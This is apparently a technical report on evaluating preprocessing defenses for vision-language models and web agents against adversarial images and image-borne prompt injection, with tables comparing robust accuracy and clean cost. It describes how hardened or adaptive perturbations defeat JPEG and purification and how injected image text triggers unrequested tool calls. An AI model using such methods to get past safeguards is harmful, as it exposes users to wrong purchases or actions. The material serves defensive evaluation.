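Raising the step limit from 15 to 50 increased the completion rate of GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 20.9% to 26.6%. A defense that makes an agent repeat clicks may therefore cause failures under a low limit but only delays under a high one. Average steps are best compared on tasks that the agent finishes both with and without the defense, since an agent that gives up early would otherwise look efficient.

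Delay can cause errors as well as inconvenience. On a web-shop page, four draws of the tiled purifier take about 4 seconds if they run one after another. If a banner loads in that time and pushes the page down, the agent clicks where the button used to be. This error doesn't occur in tests on stored screenshots, because they don't change while the purifier runs.

Testers should count harmful wrong actions separately, because task completion counts all failures the same way. Clicking "Delete" instead of "Download" may destroy a file, which is worse than wasting a step by clicking on empty space. Testers should use dummy accounts and mark in advance every control that pays, deletes, sends or publishes. Some agents, including Qwen-UI-Agent, can ask the user to confirm such actions. Testers should also log wrong actions that the confirmation stopped, since a hurried user might have approved them.

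Harmful actions may be rare, so finding none in a small test is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent takes no harmful action in 300 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would take 100 harmful actions daily.

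## Comparing protection at equal clean cost

Most preprocessing defenses have an adjustable strength, such as JPEG's quality setting or a purifier's noise level. A stronger setting usually protects better but does more harm to clean images, so measuring each method at a single setting is not enough to rank them. In Lin and colleagues' web shop, JPEG at quality 10 gave higher robust accuracy than diffusion purification at a noise level of 0.1 (68.3% versus 51.7%), but it also lowered clean accuracy more (by 7.5 points versus 1.0).

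### From single settings to a curve

Testing each method at several settings gives a curve of robust accuracy against clean cost. The better method has the higher robust accuracy at the clean cost a deployer can accept.

The table shows points on these curves for Qwen3-VL-8B, measured on 200 clean and 60 attacked pages. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. Lin and colleagues tried eight perturbations per page and scored each defense on the most damaging one. Without a defense, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so its robust accuracy was at most 28.3%.

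| Defense | Setting | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Quality 95 | 1.0 | 28.3% |
| JPEG | Quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| JPEG | Quality 20 | 5.5 | 48.3% |
| JPEG | Quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| Bit depth | 8 levels per channel | 3.0 | 36.7% |
| Bit depth | 4 levels per channel | 10.0 | 35.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 24/255 | 4.0 | 48.3% |
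| Purification, one noise level | 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| Purification, one noise level | 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| Purification, one noise level | 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| Purification, one noise level | 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Purification at noise level 0.3 beats JPEG at quality 10 on both clean cost and protection, so it is the better choice however the two are weighed. The curves also show that some settings are not worth using. For example, raising the purifier's noise level from 0.3 to 0.4 more than doubles the clean cost without improving protection, probably because the purifier itself then spoils many product photos.

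Comparing defenses at equal clean cost means reading all the curves at the same horizontal position. For each simple transformation, Lin and colleagues take the setting with the largest clean cost that does not exceed the purifier's. Their purifier, a four-step, tiled version of Divide-and-Conquer, has a clean cost of 3.0 points, so the settings chosen are JPEG at quality 60, 8 levels per channel and noise of 8/255. Three of the eight perturbations were hardened for web processing, meaning the attacker had optimized them to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Against these three, the purifier kept 85.0% robust accuracy and the best simple transformation kept 40.0%, a gap of 45.0 points (95% interval 30.8 to 55.8).

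The purifier kept 87.5% against all eight perturbations. Adding attacks should never raise this figure, but the difference is only one and a half pages and probably comes from the purifier's random draws.

The match is uncertain because the interval for the purifier's clean cost runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points. If the true clean cost were 6.5 points, the best simple transformation within that limit would keep 48.3%, almost 40 points less than the purifier. The result also held on 273 new attacked pages, where the purifier kept 83.2% and the matched transformations kept at most 44.0%.

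A match is valid for only one model and task. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the purifier lowered the clean score in the shop by 2.5 points, and the JPEG quality that matched this loss was 30 instead of 60. The purifier still led by a similar margin, 78.3% to 28.3%. But the same purifier lowered clean scores far more on questions about text, so its lead in the shop does not show that it is the better choice for invoices.

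Matching defenses on clean accuracy can also test whether an added component is useful. SSNI, the purifier that estimates a noise level from each input, kept 56.7% in the shop, while a fixed level of 0.175 had the same clean accuracy and kept 75.0%. Lin and colleagues found that SSNI's estimate barely rose when the attacker added broad, smooth patterns, which look like ordinary image content. DiffCAP lowered clean accuracy in the shop by only 1.0 point but gave almost no protection, keeping 30.0%. A fixed level of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by the same amount and kept 51.7%.

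### How the assumed attacker changes the verdict

On these pages, JPEG and blur kept 95.0% to 96.7% robust accuracy against Seip and Hein's attack at a budget of 8/255, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against the hardened perturbations at 64/255. A deployer who saw only the first test would conclude that simple preprocessing was enough.

Hardening accounts for much of this difference. The five unhardened perturbations hit their target on 41 of 60 undefended pages, but on only 2 after ordinary web processing, which halved the photo's size, compressed it at quality 75 and enlarged it again. The hardened perturbations hit their target on 37 pages before this processing and 31 after it. An attacker who anticipates the processing can therefore remove most of the protection it seems to offer, even without knowing which defense the deployer uses.

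The next table compares robust accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defense and an adaptive one, on the same 60 pages.

| Defense | Clean cost (points) | Attacker unaware of the defense | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purification at level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
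| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger version | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Against a well-informed attacker, JPEG goes from weak to nearly useless. Four-step purification keeps its lead but falls 30 points below the 87.5% a deployer might expect.

The preferred setting may also change with the type of attacker. The stronger version of Divide-and-Conquer loses 2.3 more points on clean pages than the weaker version. It gains only 1.7 points of robust accuracy against an unaware attacker, which hardly seems worthwhile, but it gains 23.3 points against an adaptive one.

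### Upper bounds and weak attacks

A page is vulnerable if an attack finds a perturbation that fools the defended model, but when an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, apart from sampling error.

The bound is probably looser for purifiers than for JPEG. Attacking a purifier requires tracking how each pixel affects the answer through several denoising steps, with new random noise each time. JPEG's 8.3% is strong evidence that JPEG fails, but the purifier's 57.5% is weaker evidence that the purifier works.

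To check whether the attack was too weak, Lin and colleagues tripled the number of iterations and added a fresh start on 20 pages. Accuracy with purification at level 0.2 fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the original attack had stopped too early and the 50.8% in the table is probably too high. Accuracy with four-step Divide-and-Conquer fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%.

Another check varies the perturbation budget. A larger budget permits everything a smaller one does, so an effective attack should do at least as much damage when its budget grows. On 10 pages, four-step purification kept 70% at 8/255 and at 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The rise to 75% is only half a page, too small to mean much. But this check left out 64/255, the budget of the main test, and the longer attack at that budget had started from 97.5%. The two checks may have used different pages, which could explain the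 higher figure. Running both on the same pages would show whether the attack really gets weaker as its budget grows. If it does, the attack is failing to find damaging perturbations that the larger budget allows.

Attacks on randomized defenses also need to average over enough random draws. Lin and colleagues used two draws per iteration and found that using eight changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, so using too few draws probably didn't weaken their attack.

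The adaptive tests of DiffCAP by Fu and colleagues show a different warning sign. They attacked 100 images per dataset at 8/255 and compared an unaware attacker with two adaptive ones. One adaptive attack used a single draw of the purifier per iteration, and the other averaged over three draws. These are some of the scores with DiffCAP in place, using CIDEr for COCO and Flickr30k and accuracy for the others:

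| Model and dataset | Clean | Unaware | Adaptive, one draw | Adaptive, three draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 62.7 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |

In four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, averaging over three draws did less damage than using one draw, even though averaging should help the attacker. On TextVQA, the one-draw adaptive attack did less damage than the unaware attack with both models. An attacker who knows more can always use the simpler attack, so these results suggest that the adaptive searches were weak.

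The attack method is a likely reason for DiffCAP's high scores. The attack ran for 50 iterations and calculated its changes as if DiffCAP returned every image unaltered, whereas Lin and colleagues accounted for every denoising step. Fu and colleagues credit the scores to DiffCAP's choice of a noise level for each image, but a weak attack would also produce high scores.

In the shop, Lin and colleagues' adaptive attack lowered DiffCAP's robust accuracy from 25% to 10%, on only 20 pages. The perturbation budget was eight times larger than in Fu and colleagues' tests, so this does not contradict their results, but a deployer cannot assume that DiffCAP's resilience at 8/255 extends to visible perturbations. Scoring each image by its worst result across all available attacks, as Lin and colleagues do, would have prevented the reversals and given a tighter bound.

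### Counting correct answers

A defense can lower the attack success rate simply by making the image unreadable, as in the earlier example of a shop with unrecognizable pictures.

Ran and Zhao measured two kinds of attack on a model's clicks. A targeted attack succeeds if the click lands on the attacker's chosen element, and an untargeted one if the click misses the correct element. If the software cannot extract coordinates from the model's answer, the targeted attack counts as a failure and the untargeted attack as a success, although the answer is equally useless in both cases.

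Fixed JPEG compression or blur cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 44.9% on OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround to between 2.3% and 4.6%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 13.1% to 20.9% of the time. The two attacks use different perturbations, but the targeted figures alone would understate how often an attack can still make the agent miss. Neither attack was adapted to the defenses, so both sets of figures probably overstate how well the defenses work.

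*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored five defenses by attack success rate and by how closely the model's answer resembled the attacker's intended one. On COCO photographs, a defense that combines answers from randomly masked copies of an image lowered attack success to zero for two versions of MiniGPT-4. However, a defense would also score very well on both measures if the model replied that it could not make out the picture. The results therefore show that the attacker usually failed, but not how often the user got a correct answer.

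Robust accuracy also reflects the damage done by the defense. In the web shop, when pages were shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels and purified, the agent had 79.2% robust accuracy and 76.5% clean accuracy. The attack had little effect, but the agent chose wrongly on almost a quarter of the pages even without an attack. A test should report the shares of correct answers, attacker's answers and other wrong answers on the same attacked inputs, so that readers can see whether a defense restored correct answers or only replaced the attacker's answers with other wrong ones.

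### Erasing injected text

A filter that hides an injected instruction should also hide benign text of the same height, font and contrast. The attacker can choose larger lettering, but the print on an invoice has a fixed size. A filter strong enough to erase the larger instruction will erase the invoice's small print first.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) partly test this argument in *Repeat-After-Me*. They placed visible instructions on 100 document images and measured how often a model made a tool call the user had not requested. They then applied two simple treatments to the same images.

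| Treatment | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4% | 25% | 57% |

Halving the resolution almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5. But Gemini still obeyed the instruction on 57% of the same kind of images, so the text was still legible to Gemini. GPT-5.5 may have been unable to read the blurred text, or it may have read the text and ignored it.

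The second explanation is plausible because legible text does not always change a model's output. When Chen and colleagues used lettering 8 pixels high without any defense, the attack worked 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini. Lower attack success therefore does not prove that a filter erased the text or that ordinary print survived.

The defense results report attack success without accuracy on the users' own questions, so they don't allow a comparison of protection at equal clean accuracy. A tester could ask the model to transcribe the injected line and an ordinary line of the same size from each treated image. If the model can read neither, the defense also makes benign text unreadable. If it can read both, the protection depends on the model not following the injected instruction, and a different wording might overcome that. Chen and colleagues optimized the instructions against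 undefended models, so an adaptive attacker could also achieve a higher success rate than the table reports.

The most consistent defense in the same study left the image unchanged. A separate model extracted all the text from the image, and the main model received that text between warnings not to follow any instructions in it. Attack success fell to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude and 5% for Gemini. This defense removes no image detail, but the extra text and warnings could still affect benign answers, so it also needs to be tested on benign tasks.

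### How common attacks must be

Robust accuracy matters only for attacked requests, while the clean cost applies to every clean request. Whether a defense is worthwhile therefore depends on how often attacks occur.

Let p be the share of requests that carry an attack, c the clean cost and g the gain in robust accuracy over the undefended model. Averaged over all requests, the defense loses c(1 − p) points on clean images and regains gp on attacked ones. If a failure caused by an attack does L times as much harm as an ordinary error, the two sides balance when

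L × g × p = c × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the break-even attack rate:

p = c / (c + Lg)

With c = 3 and g = 50, the defense reduces total harm if more than 5.7% of requests contain an attack, assuming all failures are equally harmful. If a failure under attack is 100 times as harmful as a failure on a benign request, the threshold falls to 0.06%, or about one request in 1,700.

In the web shop, a failure under attack and an ordinary error can both mean buying the wrong product, so L may be close to 1. If an agent can send email or make payments, the attacker may choose the most damaging action available, and L could be in the hundreds. But an ordinary error, such as misreading an invoice total, may also do as much damage as a successful attack.

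The gain also depends on the attacker. If the undefended agent's robust accuracy is 28.3%, four-step purification gains about 59 points against an unaware attacker and 29 against an adaptive one. With L = 1, its break-even rate rises from 4.8% for the unaware attacker to 9.3% for the adaptive one. JPEG at quality 60 gains about 12 points against an unaware attacker, which gives a break-even rate of 20%. Against an adaptive attacker, its robust accuracy is 8.3%, so it has no measurable gain and no attack rate would justify it.

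These thresholds are rough. Varying only the purifier's clean cost across its interval moves the break-even rate against the unaware attacker from zero to about 10%. If robust accuracy is overestimated, the threshold will be too low. The formula also leaves out compute and latency.

Few deployers know how often they are attacked, but they can ask how harmful an attack would have to be to justify the defense. Rearranging the formula gives L = c(1 − p)/(pg). If one request in 10,000 carries an attack, with c = 3 and g = 50, a failure under attack must be about 600 times as harmful as an ordinary error to justify the defense.

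### Defending only suspicious images

A deployer can lower the clean cost by running a detector first and applying the defense only to the images it flags. The clean cost is the share of clean images flagged multiplied by the average drop in accuracy on those images. If a detector flags 5% of clean images and the defense lowers accuracy on them by 20 points, the clean cost is 1 point.

The loss has to be measured on flagged clean images, because they may differ from the rest. If a detector tends to flag dense pages of small print, a defense that lowers scores by 3 points on average could lower them by 20 on those pages.

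*VALD* describes a detector of this kind for photo captioning. It compares the vision encoder's vector for an image with the vectors for ten slightly cropped copies. The vectors should be similar for a genuine photo, but cropping tends to disrupt a perturbation. If the vectors differ too much, the model captions the original and all the copies, and a second check tests whether the captions differ in meaning. If the image also fails this check, a language model merges its captions, keeping the details that most of them share.

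The first check is designed to flag about 5% of clean photos. Of 1,000 COCO photos, 3.5% were still flagged after both checks with LLaVA-1.5 and 4.7% with MiniGPT-v2. To three decimal places, the average clean caption score stayed at 0.722 for LLaVA and 0.703 for MiniGPT-v2. With so few images affected, rounding can hide a real loss. A fall of 0.01 on the flagged LLaVA images would lower the average by only 0.00035, so a report should give the score on flagged images separately.

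The detector caught 99.1% to 99.9% of attacked images. *VALD* also reports a precision of 1, meaning that every flagged image was attacked, but it calculated this on sets that contained only attacked images, so no other result was possible. In real traffic, most flagged images could be harmless. If one image in 1,000 carried an attack and the detector flagged 99% of attacked images and 3.5% of clean ones, fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be attacks. These false alarms matter little if the system only treats flagged images, but rejecting them would turn away many legitimate users.

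Treating only some images saves time on average but concentrates the delay on a few users. A caption took 1.8 seconds without the defense and 1.9 seconds with the first check. Images that went through every stage took another 21 seconds.

Both attacks in the test date from 2023, and neither was designed to evade this detector. The detection rate could be much lower against an adaptive attacker, who would try to fool the detector and the model at once. The flag rate may also change with the type of image, since the threshold comes from clean photographs. Invoices and screenshots need separate calibration and separate measurements of clean cost.

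The break-even formula still applies, but it uses the lower clean cost and multiplies g by the share of attacks the detector catches. Suppose a defense has a clean cost of 3 points and regains 50 points on attacked images when it treats every image. With a detector that flags 5% of clean images and catches 99% of attacks, the clean cost falls to 0.15 points if flagged images lose no more than average. The break-even rate at L = 1 then falls from 5.7% to 0.3%.

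The break-even rate only shows when a defense is better than none, so a lower rate does not make selective treatment better than treating every image. Suppose 1% of requests carry an attack and a failure on an attacked request is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error. Per 100 requests, treating every image prevents a net harm equal to 47 ordinary errors. Selective treatment prevents 49 if the detector catches 99% of attacks, but only 25 if it catches half. Selective treatment is better here only if the detector catches more than about 94% of attacks, including those designed to evade it.

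## How reports mislead and what an honest report contains

Fu and colleagues report that, in their test with attacks of 8/255, their purifier DiffCAP lowered scores on clean images by an average of only 3.3 across two models and four datasets.

| Model and dataset | Score | Without DiffCAP | With DiffCAP | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | CIDEr | 90.1 | 92.4 | +2.3 | +2.6% |
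| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | CIDEr | 63.9 | 62.7 | −1.2 | −1.9% |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | Accuracy | 23.1 | 18.6 | −4.5 | −19.5% |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | Accuracy | 46.2 | 47.1 | +0.9 | +1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | CIDEr | 125.9 | 122.2 | −3.7 | −2.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | CIDEr | 81.7 | 78.0 | −3.7 | −4.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | Accuracy | 36.9 | 25.1 | −11.8 | −32.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | Accuracy | 74.3 | 69.9 | −4.4 | −5.9% |

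The arithmetic is right, but LLaVA loses almost a third of its accuracy on questions about text. Without the two TextVQA rows, the average loss is 1.6.

The average also mixes two units. A point of accuracy is one question in a hundred, while CIDEr measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100. LLaVA's COCO score of 125.9 could also be written as 1.259. Rescaling all the caption scores this way would reduce the average loss from 3.3 to 2.5 without changing any caption. Separate averages avoid this problem, giving a loss of 1.6 CIDEr points for captions and about 5 accuracy points for questions.

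Elsewhere, Fu and colleagues write that DiffCAP introduces "no noticeable degradation in fidelity". A reader who saw only that remark and the average would not expect trouble with text. To their credit, they print all eight pairs of scores, which makes the loss easy to find. The same table shows that little of LLaVA's remaining loss on TextVQA comes from the attack. Defended accuracy was 14.2 points below the clean baseline against an attacker unaware of the defense, and 11.8 points below it with no attack.

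Averages over models can mislead too. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, DiffPure had the lowest average attack success over eight models, but most of its lead over JPEG came from one older model, OpenFlamingo, where the attack succeeded 54.0% of the time with DiffPure and 74.4% with JPEG. Over the other seven models, the average was 21.8% with DiffPure and 22.4% with JPEG. On both commercial models, attacks succeeded less often with JPEG than with DiffPure (8.4% vs. 12.6% on GPT-4o and 8.8% vs. 10.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash). A company using either commercial model could pick the wrong defense if it looked only at the average.

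Reporting the individual results also lets readers check the arithmetic. The eight values average 42.0% without a defense and 28.9% with JPEG, but the paper reports averages of 43.25% and 29.39%.

### What a fair test of a rival defense requires

A report can also make a defense look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues' tests on TextVQA showed that a purifier can seem unusable for reading when most of the damage comes from shrinking the image first. Researchers comparing their own defense with an older one have little incentive to look for such problems in the older defense. In a fair test, researchers first check that the software reproduces a published result, then run each rival defense at native resolution if the method allows it.

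Each competing defense also needs to run at a suitable strength. Fu and colleagues used the best settings from the original papers, but DiffPure's noise level of 0.075 came from work on image classifiers. On COCO photographs attacked within 2/255, DiffCAP led DiffPure by 11.2 CIDEr points when DiffPure's noise level was 0.075, but by only 5.2 when it was 0.02. Against attacks of 8/255, DiffPure did better at the higher noise level.

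The researchers did adjust DiffCAP for strong attacks, raising its minimum noise level to 0.04 when the attack budget exceeded 4/255. A deployer doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance, so a fair comparison would either fix one setting per defense or let every defense adapt. Every defense should also get the same development images and a similar number of trial settings.

A rival defense must also suit the task on which it is tested. Fu and colleagues included CLIPure, a purifier that corrects the single summary vector that the CLIP model uses to label images. It gave captions almost no protection. With LLaVA on COCO, the score under a 2/255 attack was 4.9, compared with 4.0 without a defense. The researchers suggest that this is probably because captions depend mainly on other vectors, which CLIPure doesn't change. On ImageNet-R, a labeling task, CLIPure kept 85.4% accuracy under attack,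 slightly more than DiffCAP's 84.4%. The caption result is useful to someone who needs captions, but it doesn't show that CLIPure fails in general.

A defense's name does not always identify the method that ran. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed and tested defenses that protect language models from harmful text prompts. Their "perplexity filter" scores the model's candidate answers, while the method in the paper they cite for it screens incoming prompts. Their input filter is a deliberately conservative baseline built on simple word lists. It lowered multiple-choice accuracy on commercial models by 69.0 points, but that result is little evidence about filters that analyze meaning. Hong and colleagues disclose both choices, so a careful reader can tell which methods they tested.

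### Comparisons with a weak reference

Some reports use a strong language model to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The defended model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer beats that of a reference model. If the reference is weak, the defended and undefended models may both win most of the time, even if the defense has done real damage.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in earlier evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign, defenses that retrain a language model to ignore instructions an attacker has hidden in its text input. Their developers had compared the answers of defended and undefended models with those of davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The win rates were similar, so the developers concluded that the defenses preserved answer quality.

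Jia and colleagues used the undefended model as the reference instead. If a defense changed nothing, the defended model would win about half the comparisons, or fewer if ties counted as losses. StruQ won 21.6% and SecAlign 36.4%. Scores against known correct answers also fell:

| Model | Seven language tasks | Multiple-choice knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 |
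| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 |

SecAlign had the higher win rate but the lower score on the seven tasks, so the choice of measure changes which defense looks better. Neither defense preprocesses images, but comparing captions can mislead in the same way. A current model might beat an old captioning program on 97 of 100 photographs, and still beat it on 96 after blur makes every shop sign illegible. Scoring the model against reference answers would show that it had lost the ability to read the signs.

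Many reports on detectors give the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a detector of malicious text, flagged 89% of clean inputs on the seven tasks despite an AUC of 0.92. If an image detector raised that many false alarms, a deployer who wanted to defend only suspicious images would alter nearly all the clean ones too. The report should therefore give the false-alarm rate at the threshold the deployer will use.

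### Wrong answers and refusals

Accuracy counts both a wrong answer and a refusal as incorrect, but they affect users differently. A model that refuses to read a blurred receipt causes a delay, while one that makes up a total may cause a wrong payment.

Hong and colleagues measured both on harmless questions. The table shows how four defenses changed the results of six commercial models, in percentage points. The last two columns give the reduction in harmful answers under attack and the time per run.

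| Defense | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals | Reduction in harmful answers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | −60.6 | +68.0 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
| Back-translation | −78.5 | +5.3 | 22.0 | 15.1 |
| JailGuard | −18.2 | +20.0 | 10.0 | 79.9 |
| SmoothLLM | −2.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 104.4 |

The output filter replaces suspicious answers with a fixed refusal, which explains most of its lost accuracy. Back-translation, which rewrites the user's prompt, lost even more accuracy but added few refusals. It left the models with about 11% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably damaged the questions themselves, perhaps by dropping the answer options. A developer could try making the output filter less strict, but that would not help with back-translation.

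Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to longer answers. On five open models, SmoothLLM raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered scores by 13.0 and 13.9 points on two tests of how well models follow detailed instructions. With a preprocessing defense, a model could similarly pick a receipt's total from a list but be unable to transcribe the receipt.

A defense can also make a model refuse too little. When RPO added its optimized safety prompt to the open models, the answer changed from safe to harmful on 19.5% of all test requests, even though the requests were not disguised. When the models were under attack, RPO increased harmful answers by 3.2 points according to the main automated judge but decreased them by 0.8 and 2.0 points according to two others, so a report should name the judge it used.

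### Tasks and settings that flatter a defense

A defense that harms performance can appear harmless on a benchmark without small text. On 1,000 images from CalTech101, a set of object pictures, DiffPure raised CLIP's labeling accuracy from 83.3% to 83.6%. The same purifier reduced LLaVA's score on TextVQA by 44%. DiffCAP raised a larger LLaVA model's scores on the object-presence test POPE by 0.5 to 1.3 points. A report should include at least one task that depends on fine detail and state the size of that detail in pixels.

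Choosing settings on the test data also makes a defense look better than it is. Fu and colleagues calibrated DiffCAP's stopping threshold on image pairs from their evaluation datasets and did not say whether any of these images reappeared in the test. Any overlap probably mattered little, because the threshold stayed within 0.003 of 0.958 when they varied the number of pairs and the random selection. The step size is a greater concern, because they judged 0.01 to be the best compromise between score and running time using OpenFlamingo on COCO under a 2/255 attack, and the main results include the same combination. Researchers should choose settings on separate development images and report how many settings they tried.

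A report can also mislead by ignoring that DiffCAP uses a higher minimum noise level for strong attacks. LLaVA's 8.8-point loss on TextVQA in the main test came from a version without that minimum, so it does not belong beside the protection at 8/255. The 11.8-point loss from the 8/255 test is the figure to quote there, although it comes from only 100 images.

Some reports leave out running time. *Grounding-Driven Attack* gives the time to create an attacked image, about 10.3 seconds with its own method, but its comparison of defenses includes no times. Fu and colleagues give DiffCAP's time per image and its peak memory use of 2.5 GB, and say that these figures exclude the vision-language model. A running time is hard to interpret without the hardware, the image size and the number of draws.

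### What eight recent papers report

Eight papers from 2025 and 2026 measure how well preprocessing protects against attacks, but only four of them also report a score on clean inputs with the defense switched on.

| Paper | Preprocessing tested | Clean score with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| *Grounding-Driven Attack* | Bit depth, JPEG, two purifiers | None |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* | JPEG, DiffPure | None |
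| *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents* | Random noise | None |
| *Repeat-After-Me* | JPEG, halved resolution | None |
| *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification* | Learned JPEG, several purifiers | Captions, questions, labels |
| *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* | JPEG, bit depth, noise, several purifiers | Product choices, questions about text |
| *MissClick* | JPEG, blur | Clicks on screenshots |
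| *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents* | JPEG, blur, noise | Web-agent accuracy |

The four papers without clean scores all present attacks, and their researchers ran the defenses to see whether the attacks would survive. Attack success rates are enough for that purpose, but not for choosing a defense. For example, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack on Claude 3.7 succeeded 68% of the time with JPEG at quality 75 and 20% with a mild setting of DiffPure. These figures favor DiffPure, but a deployer would also need to know how well Claude reads a receipt after DiffPure has processed the image.

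Measuring a defense's effect on benign tasks takes one more run, on unattacked images. Ran and Zhao, who also present an attack, reported clean accuracy under each treatment. The eight papers are not a random sample, so their even split between reporting and omitting clean scores doesn't show how often other papers omit them.

### A report template

The template below has 13 fields. The last column gives example entries for an invented company that uses an open model to read totals from photographed receipts and answer questions about other photos.

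| Field | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and image path | Version, prompt, temperature, image size at the model | Open model with fixed weights and prompt, temperature 0; images stay at 1024 × 768 pixels |
| Defense | All settings, order of steps, draws, readout | Tiled purification at noise level 0.1, four steps, one draw |
| Choice of settings | Development data, number of settings tried | Best of five noise levels on 400 other receipts |
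| Tasks | Number and source of images, size of the finest detail | 1,500 receipts and 1,500 photos sampled at random from uploads, one question each; totals 10 to 30 pixels high |
| Baseline | New undefended run, changes between identical runs | Receipts 92.0%, photos 84.0%; a rerun changed 1.0% of answers |
| Clean cost | Points per task, 95% interval, margin set in advance | Receipts 2.4 (1.2 to 3.6), margin 4; photos 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4), margin 2 |
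| Changed answers | Number broken and repaired | Receipts 60 and 24; photos 33 and 27 |
| Refusals | Answers that decline or call the image unreadable | Receipts: 6 without the defense, 18 with it |
| Weakest group | Clean cost where detail is finest | 300 receipts with totals under 15 pixels high: 6.0 points (2.5 to 9.5) |
| Attacker | Access, perturbation budget, knowledge of the defense, effort | Full access to model and purifier, changes up to 8/255, 500 iterations with eight draws each |
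| Protection | Correct, attacker's and other wrong answers, at the same setting | 300 attacked receipts: correct 22% to 58%, attacker's 61% to 27%, other wrong 17% to 15% |
| Rival defense | Best simple alternative at matched clean cost | JPEG at quality 45, clean cost 2.3 points: 29% correct against its own adaptive attack |
| Time and compute | Hardware, seconds per image, memory | 1.4 seconds on one H100 processor, 3 GB |

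The report should end with a deployment statement that someone who skips the table can act on. For the invented company, it could read as follows:

We recommend using the purifier at this setting on receipts from senders outside the company. We expect it to lower accuracy on totals by 2.4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6). The loss is larger for totals under 15 pixels high, so staff should check those by hand. Against an attacker who knows the model and the defense and changes pixels by up to 8/255, the purifier raised the share of correct totals from 22% to 58%. About four in ten attacked receipts still gave a wrong total. If such an error does no more harm than an ordinary misreading, the defense is worthwhile only when more than about 6% of receipts carry an attack. The test did not cover written instructions, larger perturbations, screenshots or other models. It should be repeated whenever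 the model, the image size or the purifier changes.
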